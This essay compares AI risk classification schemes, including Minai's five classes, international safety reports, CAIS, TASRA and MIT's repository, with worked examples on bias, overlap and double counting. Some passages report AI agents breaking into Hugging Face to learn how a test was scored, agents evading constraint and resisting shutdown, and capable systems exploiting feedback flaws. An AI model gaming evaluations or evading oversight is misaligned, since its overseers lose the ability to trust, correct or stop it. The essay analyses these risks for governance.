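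A simple example shows how this could happen. Suppose that in every million tasks, an AI system causes 50 harms by pursuing aims of its own. It also receives 100 harmful requests that get past its safeguards, and it is unreliable enough to carry out only 40 of them. The total is 90 harms. Better alignment reduces the first kind of harm from 50 to 10, but the system now follows instructions so reliably that it carries out 90 of the 100 harmful requests. The total rises to

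10 + 90 = 100

If the developer blocks half of those harmful requests before they reach the system, the total is 50 + 20 = 70 harms without better alignment and 10 + 45 = 55 with it. Better alignment reduces the total here only if fewer than 80 harmful requests get through per million tasks. The numbers are invented, and adding them assumes that all harms are equally bad, but the example shows that the value of a measure against one source can depend on how well people control another.

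One objection is that the obedient system in this example is not really aligned. If its developer intended it to refuse harmful requests, it fails to do what the developer wanted when it carries them out. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that alignment need not increase misuse in principle, and a system that reliably refuses harmful requests would reduce both risks. But this helps only if the developer has good aims and keeps control of the system. Someone who steals or downloads a model can retrain it, and the techniques for giving a system good aims may work just as well for giving it bad ones.

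Shah and colleagues describe the same property as an advantage, because if developers can align models to arbitrary targets, governments can set rules for how models should behave and expect developers to be able to follow them. But an authoritarian government could use that ability to make models report dissidents. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung therefore regard good governance as especially important, together with more robust models and methods for controlling AI systems. Their remedy is partly political, which fits Minai's view that technology alone cannot deal with malicious use.

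### How much of the rationale survives

If Minai's rationale means that each class has a separate set of measures, it fails. Monitoring, staged deployment and incident reporting are useful for every operational class, and some risks in the same class share almost no measures. DeepMind's researchers grouped risks by measures from the start, and their lists still overlapped. China's committee wrote separate safeguards for each class but put most of its advice elsewhere.

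A weaker claim is well supported, that the source of a risk affects whether anyone will try to defeat a measure, what the people using it should look for, and whether the developer can fix the problem. A safeguard that fails once in a thousand times may be good enough for a confused customer but not for a thief who keeps trying, and a company cannot find psychological harm in its records if it searches them only for fraud.

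The trade-offs are another reason to keep the classes, whether or not each has its own measures. Someone who proposes a measure usually has one risk in mind. If a developer is deciding whether to let people download a model, its security team may think only of attackers, and its customers only of their dependence on the company. Going through all five classes would make each group consider the other's concern. They would also have to ask whether businesses that download the model will use it for decisions it was never tested for, whether people will retrain it into a more addictive companion, and whether anyone could still shut down a copy that began to pursue its own aim.

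## Comparing the classes with the large multi-author reports

Large groups of experts have also drawn up lists of AI risks, which a developer could use as a checklist instead of Minai's classes. Minai criticises one of them, the consensus paper that Yoshua Bengio and co-authors released as a preprint in October 2023. Its 25 authors include the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. The journal *Science* published a revised version in May 2024.

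### The consensus paper

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) warns of eight risks to society, in almost the same words as the preprint that Minai quotes. The table assigns each risk to Minai's operational classes, with an example for every class that fits.

| Risk | Classes | Examples, in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Greater social injustice | Model, application, psychological | A hiring program learns old prejudices; an accurate insurance program charges the poorest people most; rejected applicants don't appeal because a calculation seems fair |
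| Less social stability | Application, malicious use | A town's main employer automates most of its jobs; an agitator posts fake footage of a massacre |
| A weaker shared understanding of reality | Model, application, malicious use, psychological | A chatbot invents facts; a feed promotes whatever provokes people; a campaign posts fake videos; readers believe anything a chatbot tells them |
| Large-scale crime or terrorism | Malicious use | A gang automates its ransomware attacks |
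| Greater global inequities | Model, application | Chatbots make more mistakes in languages with little training data; firms in rich countries automate work they used to buy from poor ones |
| Automated warfare | Model, application, malicious use | A weapon mistakes an ambulance for a lorry; an accurate weapon strikes without anyone judging the attack; a militia uses one to massacre civilians |
| Mass manipulation tailored to each person | Malicious use, psychological | A propagandist runs thousands of chatbots; a companion built to hold attention draws lonely users away from their friends, though nobody intended it to |
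| Pervasive surveillance | Application, malicious use | Police lawfully film a whole city to find criminals, and people stop feeling free to meet; a government tracks its critics |

Only crime and terrorism fits a single class, so Minai has a point. Someone else might fill in some of the rows differently, but would struggle to put each of the other seven risks in a single class, because they are harms or activities that can begin in several ways.

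The list is more orderly than it looks. The authors say AI threatens justice, stability and shared reality "if not carefully designed and deployed", a condition that points to model and application risks. They link inequities, warfare, manipulation and surveillance especially to a few powerful actors.

The large multi-author reports distinguish sources of risk more carefully when they discuss autonomous AI. Malicious people could deliberately give a system harmful goals. Well-meaning developers could do so by accident, because the reward signal used in training leaves out part of what they want, or because the system later meets situations that its training did not cover. People could also voluntarily hand over power to AI, if companies and armies that still check every AI decision fall behind those that don't. Minai would class the deliberate case as malicious use, the accidental one as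 an essential risk and the voluntary one as an application risk.

The authors could also reply that they never set out to write a taxonomy. They wrote a few pages to persuade governments and companies to act. The paper asks large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. It also asks governments to require incident reports, register the most advanced systems, and give outside auditors thorough access to them from the start of development. The auditors would look for dangerous abilities, including breaking into computers, making pathogens that could start a pandemic, and self-replication. One audit would therefore cover both malicious use and loss of control, and dividing the risks by source would not make the audit easier.

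Bengio, Hinton and colleagues go further and claim that present and emerging risks often share mechanisms and solutions. They cite other work for this instead of arguing for it themselves, but two cases already described fit the claim. Chai rewarded its chatbot for keeping people talking, whether or not this did them good. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, apparently to learn how a test was scored, which is not the same as doing well on it. If both systems were pursuing a poor substitute for what people wanted, better ways of specifying goals could reduce both emotional dependence and loss of control.

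Sorting by source makes a weakness in their plan easier to see. The plan focuses on the few most powerful systems, with strict requirements that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain levels of capability. This approach suits a model that could help someone make a pathogen. But pervasive surveillance is one of the eight risks, and a government can track protesters with ordinary face recognition that would not reach any such threshold.

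### Three categories and eight subsections

Bengio also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. The 2026 edition divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, with eight subsections in total.

| Category | Subsection | Closest class in Minai's scheme | Another class involved |
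|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | AI-generated content and criminal activity | Malicious use | Model: users can bypass the safeguards of image generators |
| Malicious use | Influence and manipulation | Malicious use | Psychological: users become dependent on a companion |
| Malicious use | Cyberattacks | Malicious use | Model: attackers can hijack a badly protected agent |
| Malicious use | Biological and chemical risks | Malicious use | Model: developers release biological design tools without safeguards |
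| Malfunctions | Reliability challenges | Model | Psychological: users trust confident wrong answers |
| Malfunctions | Loss of control | Essential | Malicious use: someone directs a system to escape control |
| Systemic risks | Labour market impacts | Application | Psychological: workers lose skills they no longer practise |
| Systemic risks | Risks to human autonomy | Psychological | Model: developers train companions to hold attention |

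The two schemes correspond fairly well. Malicious use is nearly the same in both. The 2026 report's malfunctions category combines Minai's model and essential classes, and its systemic risks category combines his application and psychological classes. The report is much more detailed on malicious use, which takes up four of its eight subsections. It has no subsection on several of Minai's examples, such as self-driving vehicles, autonomous munitions and oppressive surveillance.

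Bengio and colleagues warn that their three categories are "not exhaustive or mutually exclusive", and at least one harm falls outside all three. An employer might buy a program that ranks job applicants well, then dismiss the staff who used to hear appeals. An applicant's loss of a fair hearing clearly belongs in Minai's application class. It fits none of the three categories because nobody is malicious, the program has not malfunctioned, and one employer's use is not widespread deployment.

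A critical response to the 2025 edition, *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), is relevant to the same gap because it argues that reliability is related to safety but not the same thing. The ranking program is perfectly reliable, and the harm comes from what the employer removed when the program arrived. A reader who classes harm to individuals as either misuse or malfunction will overlook such cases until enough employers do the same thing to affect the labour market.

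### Why bias, privacy and environmental harm disappeared

The first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), used the same three categories but covered more risks. It classed bias as a malfunction, alongside unreliability and loss of control. Its systemic risks included privacy, copyright, environmental harm, and market concentration, which creates single points of failure. Minai's model risks were therefore split, with bias and false statements under malfunctions, and energy use and dependence on a few providers under systemic risks. This split has some merit because the two groups need different measures.

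After consulting widely, Bengio and colleagues limited the 2026 edition to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities because they thought scientific analysis was most valuable where uncertainty was greatest. They left bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm to other assessments, such as the one by the UN's scientific panel on AI.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has since taken up at least some of this work. Its *Preliminary Report*, published in July 2026, covers seven domains, including human rights, information and democracy; individual flourishing, autonomy and child safety; and the economy. Environmental effects share a domain with security. The domains also include benefits and methods of governance, so they divide up a wide field of research and are not meant as a list of risks.

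The 2026 edition still discusses two of Minai's other model risks, electricity and opacity, but no longer as risks. Bengio and colleagues treat electricity as a possible limit on AI's growth and opacity as an obstacle to managing risks. They estimate that the largest training runs of 2030 will need 4 to 16 gigawatts. A power company or an auditor would find both discussions useful, but someone looking for harms could miss them.

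The omissions reflect the report's scope rather than a fault in its categories, since bias would fit under malfunctions. But a company that uses the 2026 edition as its only checklist will still overlook bias. Minai's classes make this mistake less likely because they have no minimum level of capability, so they cover a crude loan-scoring program as well as the latest chatbot.

### Psychological risks in two places

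The 2026 edition puts manipulation under malicious use and dependence on AI under systemic risks because they differ in intention. A fraudster means to manipulate a victim, whereas a student can gradually stop thinking for herself without anyone intending it.

The division does not hold up well even within the report. The subsection on manipulation also covers companions that foster dependence because their developers trained them to hold attention, even if nobody wanted that result. And the subsection on autonomy defines autonomy in a way that should make manipulation a threat to it. Bengio and colleagues divide autonomy into authenticity, which means your values and motives are your own and not the result of deception or manipulation, and agency, which is the ability to act on your choices. Both depend on competence, the ability to understand, plan and exercise self-control. By that definition,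 a manipulated voter has lost some autonomy whether or not anyone meant to manipulate her.

"Systemic" is also an odd label for some kinds of dependence. The Belgian man who died after six weeks of conversations with a chatbot would have been in the same danger as the app's only user. Widespread deployment matters more for effects on society, such as a whole profession losing a skill. Minai had these effects in mind when he wrote that psychological risks would reshape society.

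Minai keeps the two subjects together, which helps designers of companion chatbots, who have to think about warmth, flattery and dependence at the same time. Investigators need to know whether to look for a culprit, so separating the subjects helps them.

### Loss of control beside ordinary unreliability

Putting loss of control and unreliability in the same category makes sense if a malfunction is anything a system does that nobody intended. A chatbot that invents a court case and an agent that resists being shut down both fit that description. Bengio and colleagues keep the two risks in separate subsections and reserve "loss of control" for cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible.

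The two risks can move in opposite directions. As AI has become more capable, many ordinary failures, such as invented facts, have become less common. But early evidence suggests that more capable systems are also more likely to find and exploit flaws in the feedback they receive. Suppose a regulator counts 1,000 harmful mistakes and 5 attempts to evade oversight in one year, then 600 mistakes and 50 attempts the next. Total malfunctions fall by 35%, from 1,005 to 650, even though the more dangerous kind increases tenfold. Minai's division between model and essential risks would show that increase.

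The category also includes cases that are not malfunctions. Bengio and colleagues note that a person could instruct an AI system to undermine human control, either out of malice or because they think humans should have less of it. People who become attached to an AI system may also want to free it from restrictions for ethical reasons. A psychological source would then contribute to loss of control, a connection that neither scheme makes obvious.

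The Hugging Face break-in has since challenged these distinctions. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause loss of control. Seven months later, the UN panel published a brief on the break-in. According to the press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the incident combined the three conditions researchers had warned about: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. The panel sees neglected cybersecurity as the immediate lesson but is more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own. These two points match the contributing model source and the main essential source in the worked case.

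The break-in was arguably a loss of control as the panel defines it, which is any situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, because the agents evaded constraint for a time. It does not meet the February definition, because people did stop them. Anyone comparing the two bodies' counts of "loss of control" would need to check which definition each count uses.

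### Two meanings of "systemic"

Bengio and colleagues call a risk systemic if it results from the widespread deployment of highly capable general-purpose AI across society and the economy. Under the EU's AI Act, a systemic risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, significantly affect the EU market, and be able to spread widely through the products and services built on those models.

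If a powerful model helps a terrorist make a virus, that is a systemic risk under the EU's definition, because the model's capabilities threaten public health on a large scale. The *International AI Safety Report* classifies it as malicious use, because it takes one determined person rather than widespread deployment. The report classifies lost clerical jobs as a systemic risk, but they would probably not qualify under the EU's definition if any ordinary chatbot could do the clerks' work.

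The EU's category of systemic risk covers risks from every part of Minai's scheme. Recital 110 of the AI Act, one of the explanatory passages before the law's articles, gives examples such as major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, and the spread of false or discriminatory content. Some of the bias that the 2026 report leaves out is therefore a systemic risk in European law. The recital also lists conditions that influence these risks, including misuse, the model's reliability, fairness and security, and its level of autonomy. These correspond roughly to Minai's malicious-use, model and essential sources. European lawmakers reasonably combined the two approaches by defining the category by harm and using sources to explain what makes the harm more likely.

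### Five areas sorted by impact

The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in China, published its own report on frontier AI in November 2026. In it, Qiao and colleagues sort risks by their impact into five areas. They acknowledge that military uses are important but exclude them, so the scheme does not cover autonomous munitions.

| Area | Main classes in Minai's scheme | Example of a risk |
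|---|---|---|
| Misuse and criminal risks | Malicious use | A caller with a cloned voice asks for money |
| Information integrity risks | Malicious use, model | A fake video or a chatbot's mistake misleads voters |
| Critical system risks | Model, psychological, malicious use | A hospital's system fails after staff have come to rely on it too much |
| Social cognition and structural risks | Application, psychological | Young people find fewer jobs, or lose the habit of judging for themselves |
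| Catastrophic and existential risks | Essential, malicious use | A highly autonomous system escapes control, or dangerous capabilities spread |

Despite the stated principle, not all the areas are impacts. Misuse is a kind of conduct, and it can harm information or critical systems as easily as people's finances. Before Ireland's 2025 presidential election, for example, a deepfake video falsely announced that the candidate Catherine Connolly had withdrawn, which was both a misuse of AI and a source of false information. Qiao and colleagues accept that one incident often involves several areas, and they put this one under information integrity because of its main impact. In Minai's scheme it would be malicious use.

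They choose responses by how urgent a risk is and how far-reaching or irreversible its consequences could be, rather than by area. Urgent but local harm needs a quick response, while harm that builds up slowly across society needs long-term monitoring. If a risk is urgent and its consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse, developers should assess it before release and keep a way to intervene afterwards. Routine management is enough for other risks.

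This method separates risks that Minai would keep together. Cloning a voice for fraud and engineering a virus are both malicious uses. After a fraud, a bank can often repay the customer and improve its checks, but nobody can recall a virus, so defenders have to succeed the first time. Urgency and severity therefore determine when people must act and how much failure they can tolerate, but, like the emergency planners' risk matrix, they do not show which countermeasure to choose.

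### When overlap is harmless and when it is costly

All these schemes put some risks in more than one place, which is often harmless. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* covers companion chatbots under both manipulation and autonomy, and each subsection refers to the other. The repetition takes a few extra minutes to read, but it makes the evidence easier to find, whichever subsection a reader opens first.

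Overlap becomes costly when people add up the categories. Suppose the police record 500 AI incidents as crimes and a media regulator records 300 as false information. Both lists include 200 deepfake advertisements in which a politician appears to recommend a fraudulent investment. Adding the lists gives 800 incidents, but there were only

500 + 300 − 200 = 600

If the next year also has 600 incidents but 300 of them are on both lists, the sum rises to 900. A newspaper could report a 12.5% increase although only the overlap had grown. Qiao and colleagues avoid this error in their chart of harms by stating that the percentages are shares of all harm labels and that one incident can have several labels.

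Double counting can also waste money. Suppose a service that detects deepfakes costs €1.5 million a year and prevents €1 million of losses. If the police and the regulator each claim the full €1 million as a benefit, the government will count €2 million in benefits and buy a service that loses €500,000 a year.

The other harmful kind of overlap leaves no one responsible for a risk, because everyone who deals with part of it assumes that someone else is responsible for the whole. Bengio and colleagues distinguish active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human control, from passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI so much that they can no longer manage without it. Their subsection on loss of control covers only the active kind. In a footnote, they refer readers to the subsection on autonomy for the passive kind, but add that this subsection only partly discusses similar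 scenarios.

The same thing could happen inside an organisation. Suppose a tax authority first lets AI prepare assessments, then lets it check them, and finally lets it approve most of them. Its security team watches for AI agents that break the rules, and its training department watches for staff losing their skills. Neither team asks whether the authority could still collect taxes if it had to switch the AI off. Minai's classes would not solve this by themselves, because handing over the decisions is an application risk, losing the skills is a psychological one, and pressure to keep up with other agencies would be structural. The authority would do better to make one official responsible for the question. Every year, that official could have staff process a week's tax returns without AI and give the results to whoever decides how much more to automate.

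## Comparing the classes with other schemes that sort by cause

Other researchers had sorted AI risks by cause before Minai wrote his essay. Unlike his classes, some of their schemes cover competition, as well as harms that nobody in particular causes.

### Yampolskiy's eight pathways

About eight years before the essay, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy classified the ways an AI system can become dangerous by timing and cause in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015). The system may acquire its dangerous property before or after deployment, and the cause may be a person acting on purpose, a person's mistake, the system's environment, or the system itself. Combining the two times with the four causes gives eight pathways.

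The same fault can have different causes. Suppose a medical AI system earns a reward for each cancer case it prevents, and a plus sign in its code becomes a minus, so that it tries to cause as many cases as it can. If a programmer types the wrong sign before release, the cause is a mistake. If a hacker changes the sign after release, the cause is deliberate. If a cosmic ray alters the stored value, the cause is environmental, and if the system rewrites its own code, the cause is internal. A second programmer might catch the typing error, but catching the change made by a cosmic ray requires hardware that detects altered values.

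Minai's classes leave out timing, although it affects who can act. A developer can delay release until a fault is gone, but after release someone has to find and repair every copy. This division is less clear for systems that change after release, and Yampolskiy concedes that it becomes very blurry when an AI system improves itself.

Yampolskiy's scheme starts from a dangerous system, so it doesn't help much to classify harm done by a sound one. He calls unemployment caused by AI a mild danger but doesn't assign it to a pathway. The case of a voter who misapplies a chatbot's correct answer has no obvious place either. He also admits that most of the problems he describes fit several categories. He put each one where he judged it most likely to occur, which doesn't give others a rule they could follow.

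### Competition as a cause

In 2019, the AI policy researchers Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe criticised the common practice of dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse. Writing in Lawfare, they argued that both categories draw attention to the last step before a harm, and they added a third perspective, structure. For example, two rival armies may each let software decide when to fire, even though neither wants to, because each expects the other to do it. A war could then follow without a faulty program or a malicious general.

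In 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American research organisation, listed competition as one of four sources of catastrophic AI risk.

| Source | What goes wrong | Some of the proposed measures | Closest class in Minai's scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | People use AI to cause widespread harm | Restricting access to dangerous models; making developers liable | Malicious use |
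| AI race | Companies and states rush development and hand control to AI | Safety regulation; international coordination | Application |
| Organisational risks | A developer causes an accident, perhaps because it puts profit before safety | Outside testing; staged release; better information security | Model |
| Rogue AIs | People lose control of AI with flawed or changed goals | Keeping unproven systems out of high-risk settings; safety research | Essential |

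The CAIS scheme covers only catastrophes, and none of its sources matches Minai's psychological class. It discusses three of his four application risks under the AI race: autonomous weapons, conflicts that escalate at machine speed and mass unemployment. The fourth is self-driving vehicles. CAIS traces the three shared risks to why people felt they had to hand things over to machines, rather than to what they handed over, as Minai does.

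The category of organisational risks also divides causes differently. CAIS mentions an incident in which OpenAI researchers accidentally changed a language model so that it produced the worst output it could. Minai would class this as a model risk, and an engineer could correct the code. Someone who classed it as an organisational risk would ask the managers why nobody had checked the change, and the answer might prevent a different mistake.

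*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a chapter of an AI safety textbook, sorts risks by who bears primary responsibility: people who misuse AI, misaligned AI systems, or nobody in particular, when harm emerges from AI's effects on society as a whole. It treats competition as an amplifier rather than as a separate class. Amplifiers, which also include accidents, corporate indifference and failures to coordinate, make every kind of risk more likely and more severe.

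Treating competition as an amplifier avoids a counting problem. Suppose a developer usually releases a model with 10 serious faults, but a race with a rival halves the testing time and 20 get through. The race accounts for 10 of the faults, but nobody can say which 10, so anyone sorting each fault under "model" or "race" would have to guess. It is easier to record all 20 as model risks and note that competition increased their number.

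However, rivalry may not always have another risk to amplify. If two AI advisers that work properly lead their governments into war, there may be no fault, crime or misaligned aim for the rivalry to make worse. Such cases are the best argument for giving structural risks their own class.

### TASRA's five questions

Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, computer scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, put these cases first. In *TASRA* (2023), they sort society-scale harms by who created the technology and what the creators expected. The sorter works through yes-or-no questions on these points in order and stops at the first "no".

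| Question | Type if the answer is "no" | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Is one unified group primarily accountable for creating the technology? | 1. Diffusion of responsibility | Trading programs from many companies set one another off, and share prices collapse |
| Did the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? | 2. Bigger than expected | A free advice chatbot becomes so popular that whole groups of friends drop out of college |
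| Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? | 3. Worse than expected | An email assistant gets more approval when it makes users nervous, and people come to distrust each other |
| Did they intend it to harm anyone? | 4. Wilful indifference | A company keeps a profitable product although staff warn that it may be harming users |
| Were they acting for a state? | 5. Criminal weaponisation | A gang builds drones that carry explosives |

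If all five answers are "yes", the harm belongs to a sixth type, state weaponisation, as when an army builds drones to massacre civilians.

The example for the first type is a real event, the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs from many companies interacted and wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes. People were able to reverse the damage. The system that failed consisted of all the programs together, so no single company had built it.

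The scheme has no gaps because each question separates the harms for which the answer is "yes" from all the others that reach it. A chain of five such questions sorts every harm into exactly one of six types. Critch and Russell borrowed the principle from fault tree analysis, in which safety engineers start from a failure they want to avoid and work back through every condition that could lead to it.

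The first question also filters out cases where the others don't apply. If a harm comes from dozens of systems whose makers wanted different things, it makes no sense to ask what the creators expected. Critch and Russell therefore criticise Yampolskiy's scheme for leaving a gap, since it assumes that the creators of an AI system share one intention. Their own first type covers cases where that assumption fails.

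Critch and Russell also warn that a scheme without gaps can be useless. For example, sorting harms by whether the day of the month is a prime number would give every harm a class, but it would separate a fraud on the 13th from an identical one on the 14th without helping anyone prevent either. They consider a classification useful only if it reveals new risks or suggests helpful measures. The warning also applies to Minai's top-level division, which has no gaps either.

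TASRA does suggest measures. For impacts that are bigger than expected, for example, Critch and Russell want systems to take account of how many copies are running. Sending one person to Central Park for lunch is good advice, but if a million copies of a chatbot each did so, they would cause a crush that testing a single copy would not have revealed.

The questions can still be hard to answer. Often only the company knows what it expected, and if it faces a lawsuit it has an incentive to say that it foresaw nothing, which would move the case from wilful indifference to one of the milder types. It is also unclear who counts as a creator. Critch and Russell discuss criminals who convert delivery drones into weapons under the fifth type, but the drones' original makers intended no harm. If "creators" means those makers, the answer to the fourth question is "no" and the case does not belong to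 the fifth type. Minai's malicious-use class handles the case more simply because it depends on the user's purpose.

### MIT's separate axes

TASRA and the four questions used earlier to apply Minai's classes both depend on the order in which the questions are asked. MIT's AI Risk Repository, a database of 1,725 risks extracted from 74 existing frameworks, avoids this by recording the answers separately (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026). *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM risk atlas that sorts risks by where they originate, such as in training data or in a model's output, so sorting by source is used in industry too.

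For the causal part, Slattery and colleagues started from Yampolskiy's scheme. When they tried it on a sample of risks, they found "cause" too broad, because it seemed to include intention and timing as well as who or what acted. After three rounds of changes, they had three axes, each with three options. The table shows how they divided the 1,480 risks that were described in enough detail to classify.

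| Axis | Shares of risks |
|---|---|
| Entity: whose decision or action causes the risk | AI 42%, human 38%, other 21% |
| Intent: whether the outcome was expected by whoever pursued the goal | Intentional 35%, unintentional 35%, other about 30% |
| Timing: when the risk occurs | Before deployment 13%, after deployment 62%, other 25% |

These shares describe what people have written about AI risks, not how often harm occurs. If 20 frameworks list privacy, the database has at least 20 entries on it. The researchers also followed each framework's wording, so they chose AI as the entity when a sentence began "the model generates", even if its author thought the developers were to blame. Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators could address the human share through training requirements and the AI share through technical standards. That would be unwise for any risk whose entity depends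 mainly on how someone phrased a sentence, and they point out that people have to act differently to reduce many of the risks attributed to AI.

A separate classification covers the effects. It has seven domains, divided into 24 subdomains: discrimination and toxicity, privacy and security, misinformation, malicious actors, human-computer interaction, socioeconomic and environmental harm, and the safety and failures of AI systems. The average framework covers only 8 of the 24 subdomains, so a company that relies on one could easily miss most of them.

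MIT's causal scheme puts each question on a separate axis, so voice-clone fraud is classed as human-caused, intentional and post-deployment whichever question the sorter answers first. A researcher can then search for all intentional risks, or all risks that arise before deployment, and nobody has to decide which fact matters most.

Some of the difficulty remains within the axes, however. Each axis allows just one answer, and risks that don't fit go under "other". On the entity axis, "other" includes risks whose cause is unclear and risks that arise from people and AI interacting, which is how Minai defines his psychological class. In an earlier edition with 1,612 risks, only about half of those the researchers classified had a definite answer on all three causal axes.

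The axes also overlap in practice. In that edition, Slattery and colleagues attributed 39% of the risks to humans and 34% to intention. If the two had nothing to do with each other, the share of risks that were both human and intentional would have been

0.39 × 0.34 ≈ 0.13

The actual share was about 23%. Knowing that a human caused a risk therefore makes it easier to guess the intent, so the second answer adds less information than it seems to.

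The main drawback is complexity. Three axes with three options each give 27 combinations, and combining these with 24 subdomains gives 648, while the database has fewer than three risks per combination. A hospital could assign each of Minai's five classes to a different manager, but not each of the 648 combinations, and few people could remember them all.

Chin's scheme, which describes risks along seven dimensions, reduces this problem by attaching measures to individual answers rather than to combinations of them. The dimensions allow 192 combinations but have only 15 possible answers. Chin's suggestions include checking customers' identities for an intentional risk and mapping how agents interact for a risk that involves several AI agents. A safety team can look up the measures for each answer that applies and combine them. Another dimension covers whether a harm develops in a straight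 line or through feedback and chain reactions, and Chin notes that writers often call the second kind structural. A team can therefore record that a risk is structural without having to choose between that and another class.

### A biased hiring tool at five firms

Suppose a software company trains a program on old hiring decisions and promises employers that it treats equally qualified people alike. The old decisions were unfair to people who had taken time off to care for relatives, so the program marks them down. The five firms that do most of the hiring in a small country's insurance industry all buy the program, because a firm that paid recruiters to read every application would have higher costs than its rivals.

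Before the change, each firm's recruiters overlooked 30% of good applicants, but they didn't all overlook the same ones. If their mistakes were independent, the chance that all five firms turned down the same good applicant was

0.3^5 ≈ 0.0024

or about 2 in 1,000. The program also rejects 30% of good applicants, but it rejects the same people everywhere. Now 300 in 1,000 can't get an interview at any of the five firms. No firm makes more mistakes than before, so a firm that checks only its own error rate will notice nothing.

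| Scheme | Result | Different facts or wording, and the new result |
|---|---|---|
| Minai's classes | Model risk | The company had promised nothing about fairness, and the firms let the program decide alone: application risk |
| TASRA | Type 3, worse than expected | The company knew about the bias and sold the program anyway: type 4, wilful indifference |
| MIT's axes | AI, unintentional, after deployment; unfair discrimination | The description blames the company's choice of training data: human, unintentional, before deployment |

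Minai's scheme is the most useful of the three to an engineer, because it points to the program and its data. TASRA's third type also includes the email assistant that makes people nervous, so it doesn't show where the fault lies. MIT's result depends on wording. In the earlier edition, the researchers attributed 70% of the entries on unfair discrimination to AI and only 15% to humans, although people chose the data and bought the programs.

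None of the three results shows that five firms are involved. Minai's classes come closest, because he lists dependence on one provider as an example of model risk, and a careful sorter could add it as a second entry. But suppose each firm builds its own program and trains it on the same public records. The programs might then reject nearly the same people even though the firms share no provider. In Minai's scheme, these would be five separate model risks. In TASRA, the case would become type 1, because no unified group created the technology, and the sorter would have to ask who could oversee all five firms at once.

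The reason all five firms switched is also missing. MIT's database has a subdomain for competition, but it covers races between AI developers or states, not employers trying to cut costs. The database also puts this subdomain on the axis for effects, although competition is a cause.

The harm can grow even if nobody changes the program's design. Critch and Russell tell a story in which employers use an algorithm to predict whether applicants will be arrested. Innocent people who resemble past offenders can't find work, and some start to steal. The police use the same algorithm, so they investigate more unemployed people, and the new arrests seem to confirm its predictions. Something similar could happen to the carers, because every rejection lengthens their time out of work, and the program may count this against them the following year. Checking the program's predictions against what later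 happened to people would not reveal the problem, because the program would have helped to make those predictions come true.

### Whether these are application risks

A defender of Minai's scheme could reply that structural risks are application risks. The insurers use the program for its intended purpose, and two governments that take advice from sound AI systems also use those systems as intended. Two of Minai's own examples of application risks, economic dislocation and escalating crises, already involve many parties. He also recommends policy and regulation for this class, the remedies that structural risks usually need.

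The reply works well for many structural risks that arise when people use AI. It is weaker when rival developers all shorten their safety tests. That danger exists before anyone uses the models, and the developers feel they can't take the time for careful testing, which is a common safeguard against model risks.

Even when the label fits, it can lead people to choose the wrong measure. The operator of a driverless taxi fleet can reduce crashes at dusk by keeping its cars off the road then. A single insurer can do much less by itself. If it went back to human recruiters and had 60 vacancies a year, it could hire at most 60 of the 300 people whom the others had shut out. It might be glad to hire good applicants its rivals had rejected, so competition can sometimes correct a harm as well as cause one. But at least 240 people would still be shut out. A regulator who inspected the firms one at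 a time would find the same 30% error rate as before at each and might approve all five.

Making structural risk a sixth class would bring back the problem of the 20 faults, since a sorter would have to choose between the fault and the pressure behind it. It would be simpler to keep Minai's classes and also record whether any company or person could have prevented most of the harm by acting alone. That gives ten combinations, far easier to manage than MIT's 648. The answer is "yes" when all five insurers buy the same program, because the software company could have corrected it. If each insurer builds its own, the answer is "no", and the record should go to someone with authority over the whole industry.
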